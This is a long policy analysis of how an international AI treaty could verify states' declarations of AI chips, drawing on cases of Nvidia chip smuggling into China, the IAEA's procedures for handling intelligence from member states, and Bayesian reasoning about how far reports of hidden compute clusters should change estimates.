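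The US inquiry began in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list. Shipping records show that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips still reached Megaspeed over the next eight months, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a similar figure from Bloomberg. Both figures may well come from the same customs records, so their agreement is weak corroboration. Still, the shipments show that the chip designer's customer list is not enough to trace chips, because server makers buy them, build them into machines and sell those on, often through distributors.

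Megaspeed also rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This is generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). If states declare the chips on their territory, Malaysia would declare the chips in that leased capacity.

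Because of such rentals, a reliable report that a Chinese developer trains on banned chips does not show that the chips are in China. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot rents banned servers inside China, though the company disputes the documents. An intelligence service would need to locate the chips to say which state's declaration was wrong.

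### What an exporting state knows from its own licences

For legal exports, licence applications give a government better information than intelligence does, because exporters have to identify the goods, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. Washington allowed sales of some less advanced AI chips to China in December 2025, and has since approved about 880,000 for Chinese buyers, according to records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The approved chips include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

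A licence doesn't show that a sale happened. On 24 February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had yet to sell any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 had arrived by November, less than 5 per cent of the number approved.

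If China truthfully declared 40,000 licensed imports and an American official compared that figure with the number of chips approved for export, 840,000 chips would seem to be missing, and Washington could wrongly make a serious accusation. The United States can avoid this mistake by using delivery records instead. Because it takes 25 per cent of the proceeds of H200 sales, it should be able to check those records against the money it receives.

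Licence records contain nothing about chips whose buyers avoided the system, or about models that China could buy without a licence before Washington restricted them. They have also held little information about Southeast Asia. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed licences to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Future licence records should therefore contain much more about Southeast Asia's local cloud companies. For years, though, chips sent to the region before the rule will remain harder to account for, and a baseline declaration would have to include them.

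Other governments may also doubt these records, because the exporting state holds the licence files and can choose what to show. If the importing state kept matching customs entries, the two sets together would be much more convincing than either alone.

### Hidden clusters

Builders and lenders also leave documents about the sites. In 2025 Bloomberg examined Chinese investment and construction records for 39 planned data centres in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. The operators expected to use more than 115,000 H100s or H200s, according to The Decoder, but the documents did not show how the operators would get the chips. At the time no American company had a licence to sell them these chips.

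Plans like these show where to look and what the developers hoped to install, but not whether the chips arrived. A large share of the 115,000 H100s was meant for one compound in Xinjiang. If the chips had been spread evenly, each site would have about 3,000 and draw roughly 4 megawatts, which would be hard to detect by satellite. Satellite images of the Xinjiang compound could show whether its substation and cooling equipment matched the plan, but they couldn't distinguish Nvidia's chips from Chinese ones.

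Loan documents can show which chips a data centre holds. A Shanghai company offered a server rack as security for a 96 million yuan loan, and the lender's filing in November 2026 included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and found that the rack was a GB300 NVL72 made by the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. This model holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. The rack was at the Yangtze River Delta Project in Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Megaspeed had used a picture of the project in 2024 to describe its largest data centre to investors, though Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent Nvidia hardware there.

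Gigabyte would not tell Bloomberg who first bought the rack. In another case, reporters were able to match the serial numbers of 22 Dell servers at a Shanghai company with a sale to Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and it is not known how the servers got to Shanghai. But the match shows who bought them and where they ended up, which is enough to show that they belong in China's declaration and not in Singapore's. If Dell, Gigabyte and the other manufacturers cooperated, a government could match every serial number it found with a sale.

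Comparing the description, product code and price in a customs entry can reveal mislabeled AI servers even without a serial number. In May 2025 a company with hardware at the same Shanghai site received $11 million worth of goods by air from Malaysia. The entry described them as "storage chassis", but the product code was the one for computing servers, and the price was $264,108 each. That is far too much for a chassis and about right for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. The price would have been ambiguous without the product code. At that price the shipment contained about 42 servers.

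This evidence falls far short of measuring the whole site. The filings list only hardware that borrowers used as security, a few racks and some dozens of servers, whereas local media described a project for as many as 800,000 servers. The site is also not strictly hidden, since its developers advertised it. The filings exist because lenders want a legal claim on the hardware if a borrower fails to pay. A government that paid for its own cluster would not need loans, public tenders or promotional pictures for investors, so the methods that worked in Shanghai would probably work worst against the kind of cluster that matters most for a treaty. Finding such a cluster would depend more on people who had worked there, intercepted messages and evidence from its electricity supply.

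### How official estimates of smuggled chips changed

Bloomberg described its findings about western China to more than a dozen people who knew about US smuggling investigations or the Chinese black market. According to the July 2025 summary *China's ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul*, none had heard of the plan to put so many chips in Xinjiang. They agreed that some banned chips were in China but doubted that anyone could secretly deliver so many. Two senior Biden administration officials thought that China had about 25,000 banned chips, and one added that this number would not be very concerning.

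By October 2026 US officials believed that China had already smuggled in at least 115,000 chips, according to Bloomberg's sources, as reported by Engadget. The estimate had grown at least 4.6-fold in fifteen months. Officials had also become more willing to discuss smuggling in public. In the February hearing, a lawmaker asked Peters whether it was happening, and he answered, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on."

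The two figures can't be read as a simple trend, because they came from different unnamed officials, and the Biden officials had left government in January 2025 and may have relied on older information. Some of the increase must be smuggling that took place between the two estimates, but part of it was probably a correction to the lower figure. The alleged Super Micro diversion of $510 million happened in April and May 2025, before the lower figure appeared in the press. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged a group over 74 servers worth nearly $40 million. At that price, $510 million would buy about 940 servers, or some 7,500 chips if each server held eight. That would be almost a third of the 25,000, moved through one company in about three weeks.

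Investigators had few people abroad and little reliable data on where exported chips ended up. This weakens the argument that the people Bloomberg interviewed in 2025 seem to have made, that they would have heard of a network large enough to move 100,000 chips. Suppose China had declared its chips in July 2025 and included 25,000 banned ones. The declaration would have matched what the Biden officials believed, and few people in Washington would have had grounds to challenge it. But if most of the 115,000 had already arrived, it would have omitted tens of thousands of chips.

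The later figure is not final either, since it has a minimum but no maximum. Counting chips also understates the computing power of the newest ones, because a Blackwell chip has more than twice the computing power of an H100. Epoch AI, a research institute, has tallied public allegations of diverted or missing chips totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but calls its total "neither a ceiling nor a floor". An official who uses any of these figures to test a declaration should say whether it is in chips or H100-equivalents, and what date it applies to.

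### Chips and plutonium as intelligence targets

Unlike the plutonium at Yongbyon, a chip carries no record of where it has been. Its most visible identification is a serial number on a label, and the Super Micro case suggests that such labels are easy to move. Many chips also have an electronic identity that is much harder to copy, but an inspector has to power up the chip to read it.

Plutonium's small size makes it easier to hide than AI chips. Enough for a bomb fits in one hand, whereas a militarily significant number of chips fills a warehouse. A GB300 rack weighs more than 1,500 kilograms. If each of its 72 chips counts as two and a half H100s, a cluster of 150,000 H100-equivalents would need about 830 racks, weighing at least 1,250 tonnes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in 2025 that smuggling equipment this large was implausible. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that the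 group they charged in August smuggled such equipment using forklifts and shipping containers, and sent machines by sea, by air and by truck from Hong Kong. One defendant wrote to ask that a driver prepare a forklift.

AI servers are bulky, which gives an intelligence service more chances to notice the chips, but legal trade provides cover. Server racks cross borders every day, and a smuggled one looks like the rest. Separated plutonium, by contrast, can set off radiation detectors at a border, and almost nobody has an innocent reason to move it without papers. The informative facts about a rack are therefore who ordered it and whether they could use it, which is why the 100 megawatts in Thailand were more revealing than the boxes.

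The main advantage of chips as a target is that few factories make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the great majority of Nvidia's AI processors, which reach users through a limited number of server makers. In 1992 inspectors knew which building North Korea's plutonium came from, but not how much it had produced. Nvidia chips present nearly the reverse problem, because the manufacturer knows how many it made and the uncertainty is about where they went. If TSMC, Nvidia and the server makers share their records, an intelligence service can start from a reliable world total and look for the missing chips.

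That advantage applies only to imported chips. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, announced in September 2026 that it had brought its next AI chip forward by nine months, to early 2027, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*. To estimate how many chips China makes itself, foreign services would have to watch factories inside the country, as they once watched the plant at Yongbyon. They might begin by tracking the foreign machinery and components that those factories buy.

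Intelligence services also have less time to find hidden chips than hidden plutonium. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in a bomb, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so an omission from 1992 still matters today. AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, and a hidden stock loses much of its value unless its owner keeps adding to it. But the AI models trained on those chips remain, and the owner can move them elsewhere. The US blacklisted Megaspeed about two years after it began investigating the company. In that time, a cluster of 150,000 H100-equivalents could complete many training runs far above the draft treaty's limit.

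## How the IAEA receives and checks intelligence from member states

A body verifying AI chip declarations could borrow the IAEA's rules for handling secret leads. The IAEA has more experience with suspected violations than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined, according to *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, a 2015 study from Harvard's Belfer Center. Since 1991, the agency has developed a procedure for handling other countries' intelligence, mostly case by case. The fullest official account is the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), in which Director General Yukiya Amano answered governments' questions about changes to safeguards.

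### The duty to check completeness

The standard safeguards agreement gives the agency the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including material the state has left out of its declaration. But for many years inspectors worked mainly at declared sites, and they failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

The Board of Governors responded with a series of decisions between 1991 and 1993, listed in the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). The Board asked the Director General to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, reaffirmed the agency's right to ensure that all the material was under safeguards, and approved the voluntary supply of further information. One of the texts on completeness, dated 26 February 1993, is almost certainly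 the resolution on North Korea. By then the Board already knew that the agency used intelligence. According to the IAEA's 2014 timeline, it learned in 1991 that the agency was using information that member states had collected through national means.

The legal case for using intelligence is inferred from the agency's duty to look for undeclared material, which it can hardly do by relying on the declaration alone. A sceptical government could reply that a duty does not authorise every means of fulfilling it, just as the police may not break into houses to solve crimes. The agency answers that its methods create no new rights over any state. This is convincing for receiving a report, since reading one requires nothing of the state it describes. But if the agency then demands access because of the report, it still needs an article of the agreement that allows the demand.

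The agency's duty to check completeness also extends further than its powers. In 1997 the Board approved a model additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the state has both the basic agreement and an additional protocol in force. For states with the basic agreement alone, its conclusion covers only the declared material, although it has the same duty to check completeness.

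### Who can submit a report and who sees it

Anyone can send the IAEA third-party information. Some of it comes from intelligence services, and some concerns trade, such as a company's attempt to buy equipment for a nuclear plant. In 2005 the General Conference, the annual meeting of all member states, invited governments to report refused exports and suspicious enquiries. By 2014 the agency was receiving about 150 reports of refused enquiries a year.

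States' own reports are far more numerous. In 2014, states submitted some 14,600 reports on stocks and movements of nuclear material, containing about 700,000 accounting entries. That is almost a hundred reports for every refused enquiry. The IAEA's web page *Information collection and evaluation* still describes third-party information as a very small part of the total.

Third-party information goes to the Department of Safeguards, which employs the inspectors and analysts. The department has a state evaluation group for every country with a safeguards agreement in force. A country officer leads each group, which includes specialists in that country's nuclear industry. Staff may see a document only if they need it for their official duties. This rule is older than the agency's use of intelligence. Safeguards rules from the 1960s, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation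 Studies (2026), limited access to what inspectors learned in a country to the Board and the staff who needed it. The rule originally protected the inspected state, and it now also protects whoever supplied the information.

The department keeps its data on a network separate from the rest of the agency's. It encrypts laptops and memory sticks, logs all activity and stores classified papers in safes inside locked offices. Internal and external auditors check these arrangements, which build on a confidentiality regime that the Board approved in 1997. All staff sign a confidentiality undertaking that still binds them after they leave.

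The 2014 report's aim of limiting sensitive information to a few people conflicts with its aim of having specialists analyse it together. Each additional analyst might notice a mistake but could also leak the information. The agency can dismiss an employee who leaks, but cannot prosecute them.

Papers for the Board are harder to protect because they go to governments. The 2014 report is marked "For official use only", but anyone can read it on a website about arms control law. Intelligence is therefore safest if it stays in the department and the Board receives only the agency's assessment. An intelligence service that doubts these protections can send less.

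### Checking a report

The agency first checks whether a report makes sense on its own. If the report describes a process for converting uranium, for example, a uranium conversion specialist looks for technical errors. For published material, analysts also ask whether the source is reputable, and they drop anything with no bearing on safeguards.

They then compare the report with everything else the agency knows about the state. Much of this work uses routine records. When one country reports sending nuclear material abroad, the agency looks for the matching entry in the receiving country's accounts. When two countries do joint research, it compares their declarations. It also checks declared stocks of depleted uranium, a dense metal used as radiation shielding, against a directory of the world's radiotherapy centres.

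Suppose an intelligence service claims that a company secretly shipped uranium from one country to another in March. If neither country's accounts mention the shipment, the claim is unproven but could still be true, because smugglers would not report it. If only the sending country recorded it, the IAEA has evidence that did not come from the intelligence service.

The agency also checks intelligence against swipe samples and satellite images. It compares particles from the swipes with the processes that the state has declared. Before raising a mismatch with the state, it checks for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination from elsewhere. By 2014 it also had contracts with about 20 commercial suppliers of satellite images, so it could get pictures of a suspected site without asking a government for help, which it could not do in 1992.

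The evaluation group then writes an assessment, which a division director, a departmental committee and a quality reviewer examine in turn. According to the Belfer Center, the department has also occasionally used a "red team" to double-check a conclusion.

Checking intelligence does not guarantee agreement within the agency. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that a building at Dair Alzour in Syria, which Israel had bombed in 2007, was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. Member states had supplied satellite images and a photograph that indicated concealment, and samples from the site pointed to nuclear activities. The building's features also did not fit Syria's claim that it had made missiles there. Yousry Abushady, an Egyptian safeguards inspector, argued that a reactor there was impossible. Agency sources told the Belfer Center that the safeguards department gave him a full hearing and overruled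 him.

Amano later said that the agency "does not take any information at face value" and does not discuss it in public (*Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, October 2018). The 2014 report states that some third-party information lacked credibility and some was accurate, but it gives no proportions, so outsiders cannot tell whether such information is usually accurate.

### Approaching the state first

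The agency always begins its follow-up by contacting the state concerned. It may send a letter asking for an explanation, carry out an inspection or, if the state has an additional protocol, use the wider access it allows. According to the 2014 report, this resolves the concern in most cases.

If it doesn't, the head of the safeguards department decides whether the case is credible enough to take to the Director General, who may speak to the state's ambassador in Vienna or write to a minister before telling the Board. These private contacts let a state correct an honest mistake without embarrassment, and they protect the agency if its suspicion is wrong.

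Deciding when to escalate a case requires judgment as well as measurement. The Belfer Center writes that in the North Korean case, the initial difference between reported and discovered material was 60 grams, below the agency's 100-gram threshold for a formal discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, an inspector who later headed the department, strongly suspected that there was more, so he thought the Director General should know. After considerable debate, his colleagues agreed.

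Quiet contacts also give a guilty state time to fix or hide a violation. Heinonen criticised former Director General Mohamed ElBaradei for postponing reports to the Board, because the delay let a violator fix the problem before further inspections. South Korea once refused inspectors access to a laboratory because it had signed its additional protocol but not yet ratified it, and told them to come back in a year. The refusal was legally defensible, but any evidence could have disappeared by then.

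The agency also has difficulty deciding how much to tell the accused state. In a statement on its reports about Iran, the IAEA (2009) said it had described to the Board all the third-party information that it had checked and corroborated and that the suppliers had allowed it to share with Iran. Suppliers often refuse to allow this. Tariq Rauf, former head of verification and security policy coordination at the agency, told Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that they may ask the agency to investigate without showing the accused state the information. They also often want to remain anonymous.

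How unfair it is to withhold evidence from an accused state depends on the accusation. If the evidence is a document that may be forged, the state cannot point out a wrong date or signature without seeing it. If the agency asks what is in a particular building, an innocent state can let inspectors in, though it may have military reasons not to. Most reports of hidden chips would probably name a place, so secrecy about the source would do less harm than it does in disputes over documents.

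### Why the agency has no spies

The agency depends on states' consent. A state has to accept each inspector and issue a visa, and an agreement it has signed sets out what the inspector may do. If the agency also recruited informants or intercepted messages, a government could reasonably treat every inspector as a spy and refuse entry. Member states fund the agency, with the United States paying about a quarter of its budget, so they would also have to pay for a service that could be used against them. According to Rauf, they did not even give the agency all the powers it asked for when they negotiated the additional protocol.

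The IAEA depends on national intelligence services, which choose what to share with it and when. A lack of reports about a country may mean only that governments friendly to that country have the best intelligence on it and are not sharing it. The agency can order satellite images of any country, but it cannot tell another government's informants what to look for.

The IAEA also has trouble checking the intelligence it receives. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) points out that governments degrade photographs before handing them over, which makes them harder to authenticate. The IAEA said in 2009 that it had "limited means" to check such information independently, while Rauf says that it cannot verify intelligence at all. Rauf is right that the agency cannot question the informant or examine the original recording, but it can sometimes check what the informant described, for example by taking samples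 in the building where he says he worked.

Third-party information also has far more influence than its small volume suggests. The Belfer Center found that North Korea was the only major violation the agency had detected by itself, although it had also detected relatively minor violations in Egypt and South Korea. Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, says that almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance were based on information from third parties. The two claims differ, because a violation the agency missed may come to light without foreign intelligence, for example if a new government confesses. Still, both suggest that the agency rarely uncovers a hidden programme from its hundreds of thousands of accounting entries, which explains why Russia takes the handling of intelligence so seriously and calls the system "intelligence-driven".

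### What a verifying body for chips could copy

The IAEA's rules on access, storage and review don't depend on uranium, so a chip treaty could adopt them almost unchanged. It could set up an evaluation group for each country, with specialists in chips, data centres and trade. It should also state from the start that the verifying body must check that declarations are complete and may use information from anyone. The IAEA's agreements already gave it the duty to check completeness, but it acted fully on that duty only after a failure in Iraq and several Board decisions.

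Reports of refused sales would be especially useful because they would let the body see when the same buyer tried several suppliers. Server makers and distributors turn customers away when an address looks false or an order is too large for the buyer's business. The chip trade is much bigger than the trade in nuclear equipment, so the body would probably receive far more than 150 reports a year and need automatic sorting.

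The report from the freight clerk in the earlier example could go through the same steps. He says that servers containing 150,000 H100s went to a disused factory. At eight chips each, that is 18,750 servers. At about 130 kilograms apiece, they would weigh about 2,400 tonnes and fill roughly 120 large lorries. If he remembers ten lorries, he is wrong about the number of chips or saw only part of the delivery. Analysts would then check whether the factory is on the declaration, whether any manufacturer has lost track of that many servers, and whether satellite images show a power supply of about 200 megawatts. The body would write to the state only after these checks.

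What a new body for checking AI chip declarations would lack most is the IAEA's long record of routine accounting. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, and for many of them it can compare a new claim with decades of reports. In its first year, a chip body would have only one declaration from each state. It could not easily tell a hidden cluster from a clerical error, because it would not know how many errors each country normally makes.

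Nuclear reporting also relies on national authorities, which check plants' accounts before the IAEA receives them. Hardly any country has an office that counts AI chips. Creating one would reduce honest mistakes but would help much less against a government that wanted to cheat. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, point out that the IAEA must assume that a national authority is complicit if its government diverts nuclear material.

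At first, therefore, intelligence would make up a much larger share of the information held by a body checking chip declarations than of the IAEA's. This is also when the body would have the least material of its own to check the intelligence against. Manufacturers' sales records from before the treaty could fill part of the gap, but only for imported chips.

Writing to the state first would also be riskier, because inspectors may learn little from an emptied hall about the servers that stood in it. Moving 2,400 tonnes of equipment would take days or weeks and probably be visible from above, but a state could remove a few hundred servers overnight. The body could reduce the risk by ordering satellite images of the site from before it sends its letter until the state replies.

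## How much a report should change the estimate of undeclared chips

A report of hidden chips can pass every check and still be wrong, so analysts have to judge how likely it is that the chips exist, given the report and what they knew before it arrived. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which says that evidence should strengthen a belief to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. If an intelligence service would receive a certain kind of report just as often whether or not the chips existed, that report should not change the estimate, however detailed it is.

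Let H stand for "the hidden stock exists" and R for "a service reports it". The rule is then:

P(H given R) = P(R given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(R given H) × P(H) + P(R given not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the chance, before any report, that an undeclared stock exists, and P(H given R) is the chance after the report. P(R given H) is the detection rate, or how often the service reports a stock when there is one. P(R given not H) is the false alarm rate, or how often it reports a stock when there is none.

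Suppose again that a state declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and may be hiding another 150,000. The probabilities here are invented. Before any report, the chance that the hidden stock exists is 20 per cent. A foreign intelligence service would report the stock 60 per cent of the time if it exists and 10 per cent of the time if it does not. A false report might occur because a clerk was mistaken or an analyst misread a picture.

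Of 1,000 states in this position, 200 have a hidden stock and 800 do not. The service reports 120 of the 200 and wrongly reports 80 of the 800, so 120 of its 200 reports are true. One report therefore raises the chance of a hidden stock from 20 to 60 per cent. Of the 800 states the service does not report, 80 have a hidden stock, so the absence of a report lowers the chance to 10 per cent.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A chance of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. A report is six times as likely if the stock exists than if it does not (60 per cent against 10), so it multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 4, which is 60 per cent. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio. If there is no report, the ratio is 40 divided by 90, or about 0.44.

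### What silence is worth

In this example, silence halves the chance that a state has undeclared chips, but one in ten of the states on which the service is silent still has 150,000 of them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), human sources such as spies, leaks and whistleblowers "can add confidence" that no secret data centres exist. How much they add depends on the detection rate. For silence to cut the chance from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, the service would have to detect about 96 per cent of such stocks. Silence from four independent services, each with a 60 per cent detection rate, would also be enough. In practice, the services would probably miss the same stocks, because a state that keeps its engineers away from one service keeps them away from the others.

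The detection rate also depends on what the state is hiding and how. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal but can't be fully ruled out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a cluster of that size on the seabed is technically feasible, but that the hands-on maintenance needed for large training runs would be very hard to do there and might give the site away. Chips are much easier to hide in an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract no attention. A government that cheats carefully would choose the method with the lowest detection rate, so a lack of reports is weakest as evidence about the states of most concern.

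Some analysts make the opposite mistake and treat silence as a sign of skilful concealment. In October 2002 a US estimate on Iraq listed "We are not detecting portions of these weapons programs" among its high-confidence judgments, according to *Explaining Uncertainties*, a section of the US Senate's 2004 report on pre-war intelligence. Bayes' rule does not allow this as a general habit, because anyone who would raise the estimate after a report has to lower it when no report comes. In the example, the service has a 20 per cent chance of reporting something, which would raise the estimate to 60 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance of reporting nothing, which would lower it to 10 per cent. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 20 per cent, the starting estimate.

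### Two reports from one clerk

If two independent services both report the stock, the odds are multiplied by six twice, rising from 1:4 to 36:4, which is a probability of 90 per cent. Independent here means that if we already knew whether the stock existed, a report from one service would not change the probability of a report from the other.

Suppose instead that both services heard from the same freight clerk. He always tells both of them, whether he is right or wrong, so the second report is equally likely in either case and has a likelihood ratio of one. The chance stays at 60 per cent, and would stay there if ten more services repeated his story. An official who counted the two reports as independent would put the chance of a false accusation at one in ten, when it was really four in ten. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested mainly on a single informant.

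Sources often partly overlap. Two services may have different informants but buy the same satellite pictures. Suppose that, after one service reports the stock, the other also reports it 80 per cent of the time if the stock exists and 50 per cent of the time if it does not. The second report then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 and raises the chance that the stock exists from 60 per cent to about 71 per cent.

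Even unconnected sources can mislead for the same reason. The clerk saw heavy crates arrive at a disused factory, and a satellite photographed a new substation beside it. If a company were reopening the factory to make batteries, both reports would be accurate but unrelated to AI chips. Analysts need to ask whether one innocent explanation covers all the evidence, as well as whether the sources are connected.

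### Where the estimate starts

If the starting chance is 2 per cent, 20 of the 1,000 states have a hidden stock and 980 do not. The service reports 12 of the 20 and wrongly reports 98 of the 980. Since 12 of its 110 reports are true, one report raises the chance to only 11 per cent, although the service is as good as before.

| Evidence | Starting chance 2% | Starting chance 20% | Starting chance 50% |
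|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1% | 10% | 31% |
| One report | 11% | 60% | 86% |
| Two reports from one original source | 11% | 60% | 86% |
| Two independent reports | 42% | 90% | 97% |

People often overlook this effect. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), on software said to recognise AI-written text, describes a detector that catches 95 of every 100 AI-written essays. If only 1 per cent of the essays are AI-written, about 16 per cent of those it flags are AI-written, because false alarms from the many human essays outnumber the correct results.

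Two governments can therefore read the same report honestly and disagree. An ally of the accused state that first put the chance of undeclared chips at 2 per cent will still think the accusation probably false, while a rival that started at 50 per cent will be fairly sure it is true. They would do better to argue openly about their starting estimates than about the report. Any motive the report's supplier had to invent it should be counted separately, in the false alarm rate.

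The IAEA's Board has found six states in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria). That is about 3 per cent of the 190 or so under safeguards, which gives a rough starting estimate of how likely a state is to cheat. The estimate is probably too low for a large AI power, which would have more reason to cheat and, if it is China, already has a black market in chips. Production figures can limit how many chips could be hidden. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them, and much of the rest probably could be, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A hidden stock of 150,000 is well below that limit.

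Whatever figure analysts choose, they must not count the same evidence twice. If they settled on 20 per cent partly because of a suspicious customs record, and an intelligence service then sends a report based on that record, the report should not change their estimate.

### An average of 90,000 chips

A 60 per cent chance of 150,000 hidden chips gives an expected 90,000, or 9 per cent of the declared 1,000,000. This figure is useful when, for example, adding up the expected hidden stocks of many states. It is misleading for a single state, which in this example has either no hidden chips or 150,000.

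Suppose a treaty tolerated discrepancies of up to 10 per cent, to allow for clerical errors. An official who looked only at the expected discrepancy of 9 per cent might close the case, even though there is a 60 per cent chance that the real discrepancy is 15 per cent and the state is hiding a large cluster. Otherwise the state has done nothing wrong and the suspicion should be lifted. A state that had certainly lost track of 90,000 chips in its warehouses would have the same expected discrepancy, but its problem would be poor bookkeeping.

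In practice the number of undeclared chips could be any size, so a verifying body should give a probability for each range of sizes instead of a single total. How high the probability of a hidden cluster must be to justify an inspection depends on the burden of inspecting and the harm that missing a cluster would do.

### What "moderate confidence" means

Intelligence analysts seldom state their conclusions as calculations like these. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, gives them set terms for ranges of probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "very unlikely" 5 to 20. In the example, one report makes the hidden stock "likely", and two independent reports make it "very likely".

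Confidence is a separate scale, usually with three levels, for how good the basis of a judgment is. CIS, an American cybersecurity non-profit, gives typical definitions in *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*. High confidence means good information from several mostly trustworthy sources with little conflict between them. Moderate confidence means credible and plausible information that isn't good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence generally means questionable or fragmentary information. The American standards forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) also keeps the two scales separate.

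The three confidence levels are hard to keep apart in practice. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, found that the agencies agreed on the levels but not on the criteria for them. All gave most weight to source quality, but only some considered the possibility of deception, which would matter a great deal for hidden chips. Many analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The government released the paper in 2024, and practice may have improved since it was written.

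Analysts can use numbers to express some of what the labels leave vague. If they think the false alarm rate in the example is between 5 and 20 per cent, the chance of undeclared chips after one report is between 75 and 43 per cent. "Probably about 60 per cent, but perhaps as low as 43" would be more useful to a verifying body than "likely, with moderate confidence".

### How often analysts are right

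Analysts are well calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely turn out to be true about 70 per cent of the time. In the largest study of officials' calibration, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate how likely statements about world affairs were to be true. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true only about 57 per cent of the time. Most of the officials would have scored better by answering 50 per cent to every question.

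The officials also tended to believe whatever the question suggested. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that one armed group had killed more civilians than another, and asked the rest the same question the other way round. The average answers to such pairs should have added up to 100 per cent but added up to 110. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the scores.

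Professional analysts have done much better in their written work. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from about six years of Canadian intelligence reports and found that 94 per cent gave what actually happened a probability above 50 per cent. The analysts were too cautious, and reading their "75 per cent" as 90 would have made the forecasts more accurate. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), a larger follow-up by the same researchers, also found that forecasts were well calibrated but too cautious.

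If an intelligence service reports a 90 per cent chance that a hidden stock of chips exists, the Canadian results suggest that it almost certainly does, while Friedman's suggest that it is only slightly more likely than not. The Canadians were specialists writing considered reports, and Friedman's officials were answering a quick survey, so the Canadian results are the better guide to a formal assessment and Friedman's to a minister's reaction to a briefing. Neither study tested how well analysts judge facts that a government is deliberately hiding, which a chip verifier would need to know.

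The nuclear record is closer to that problem. Good Authority, a political science website, published research finding that underestimates of other countries' nuclear programmes have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. This is compatible with the officials' tendency to believe what a question suggests, because people may believe too readily in a programme they have been told about and still miss one that nobody has mentioned.

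### Where the rates could come from

Nobody can yet check the 60 per cent detection rate or the 10 per cent false alarm rate against real cases for chips. Researchers would need a list of hidden stocks, including those the services missed, to measure the first, and a list of states known to have none to measure the second. No state has declared its chips, so neither list exists. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, but this record has the same problem, because it would not include a violation that nobody discovered.

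For nuclear weapons, some measurement is possible because time has passed and files have been declassified. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, compared 199 American assessments of whether countries would seek nuclear weapons, made between 1957 and 1966, with what the countries did. Almost 80 per cent were correct. Both rates can also be calculated from the counts in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*.

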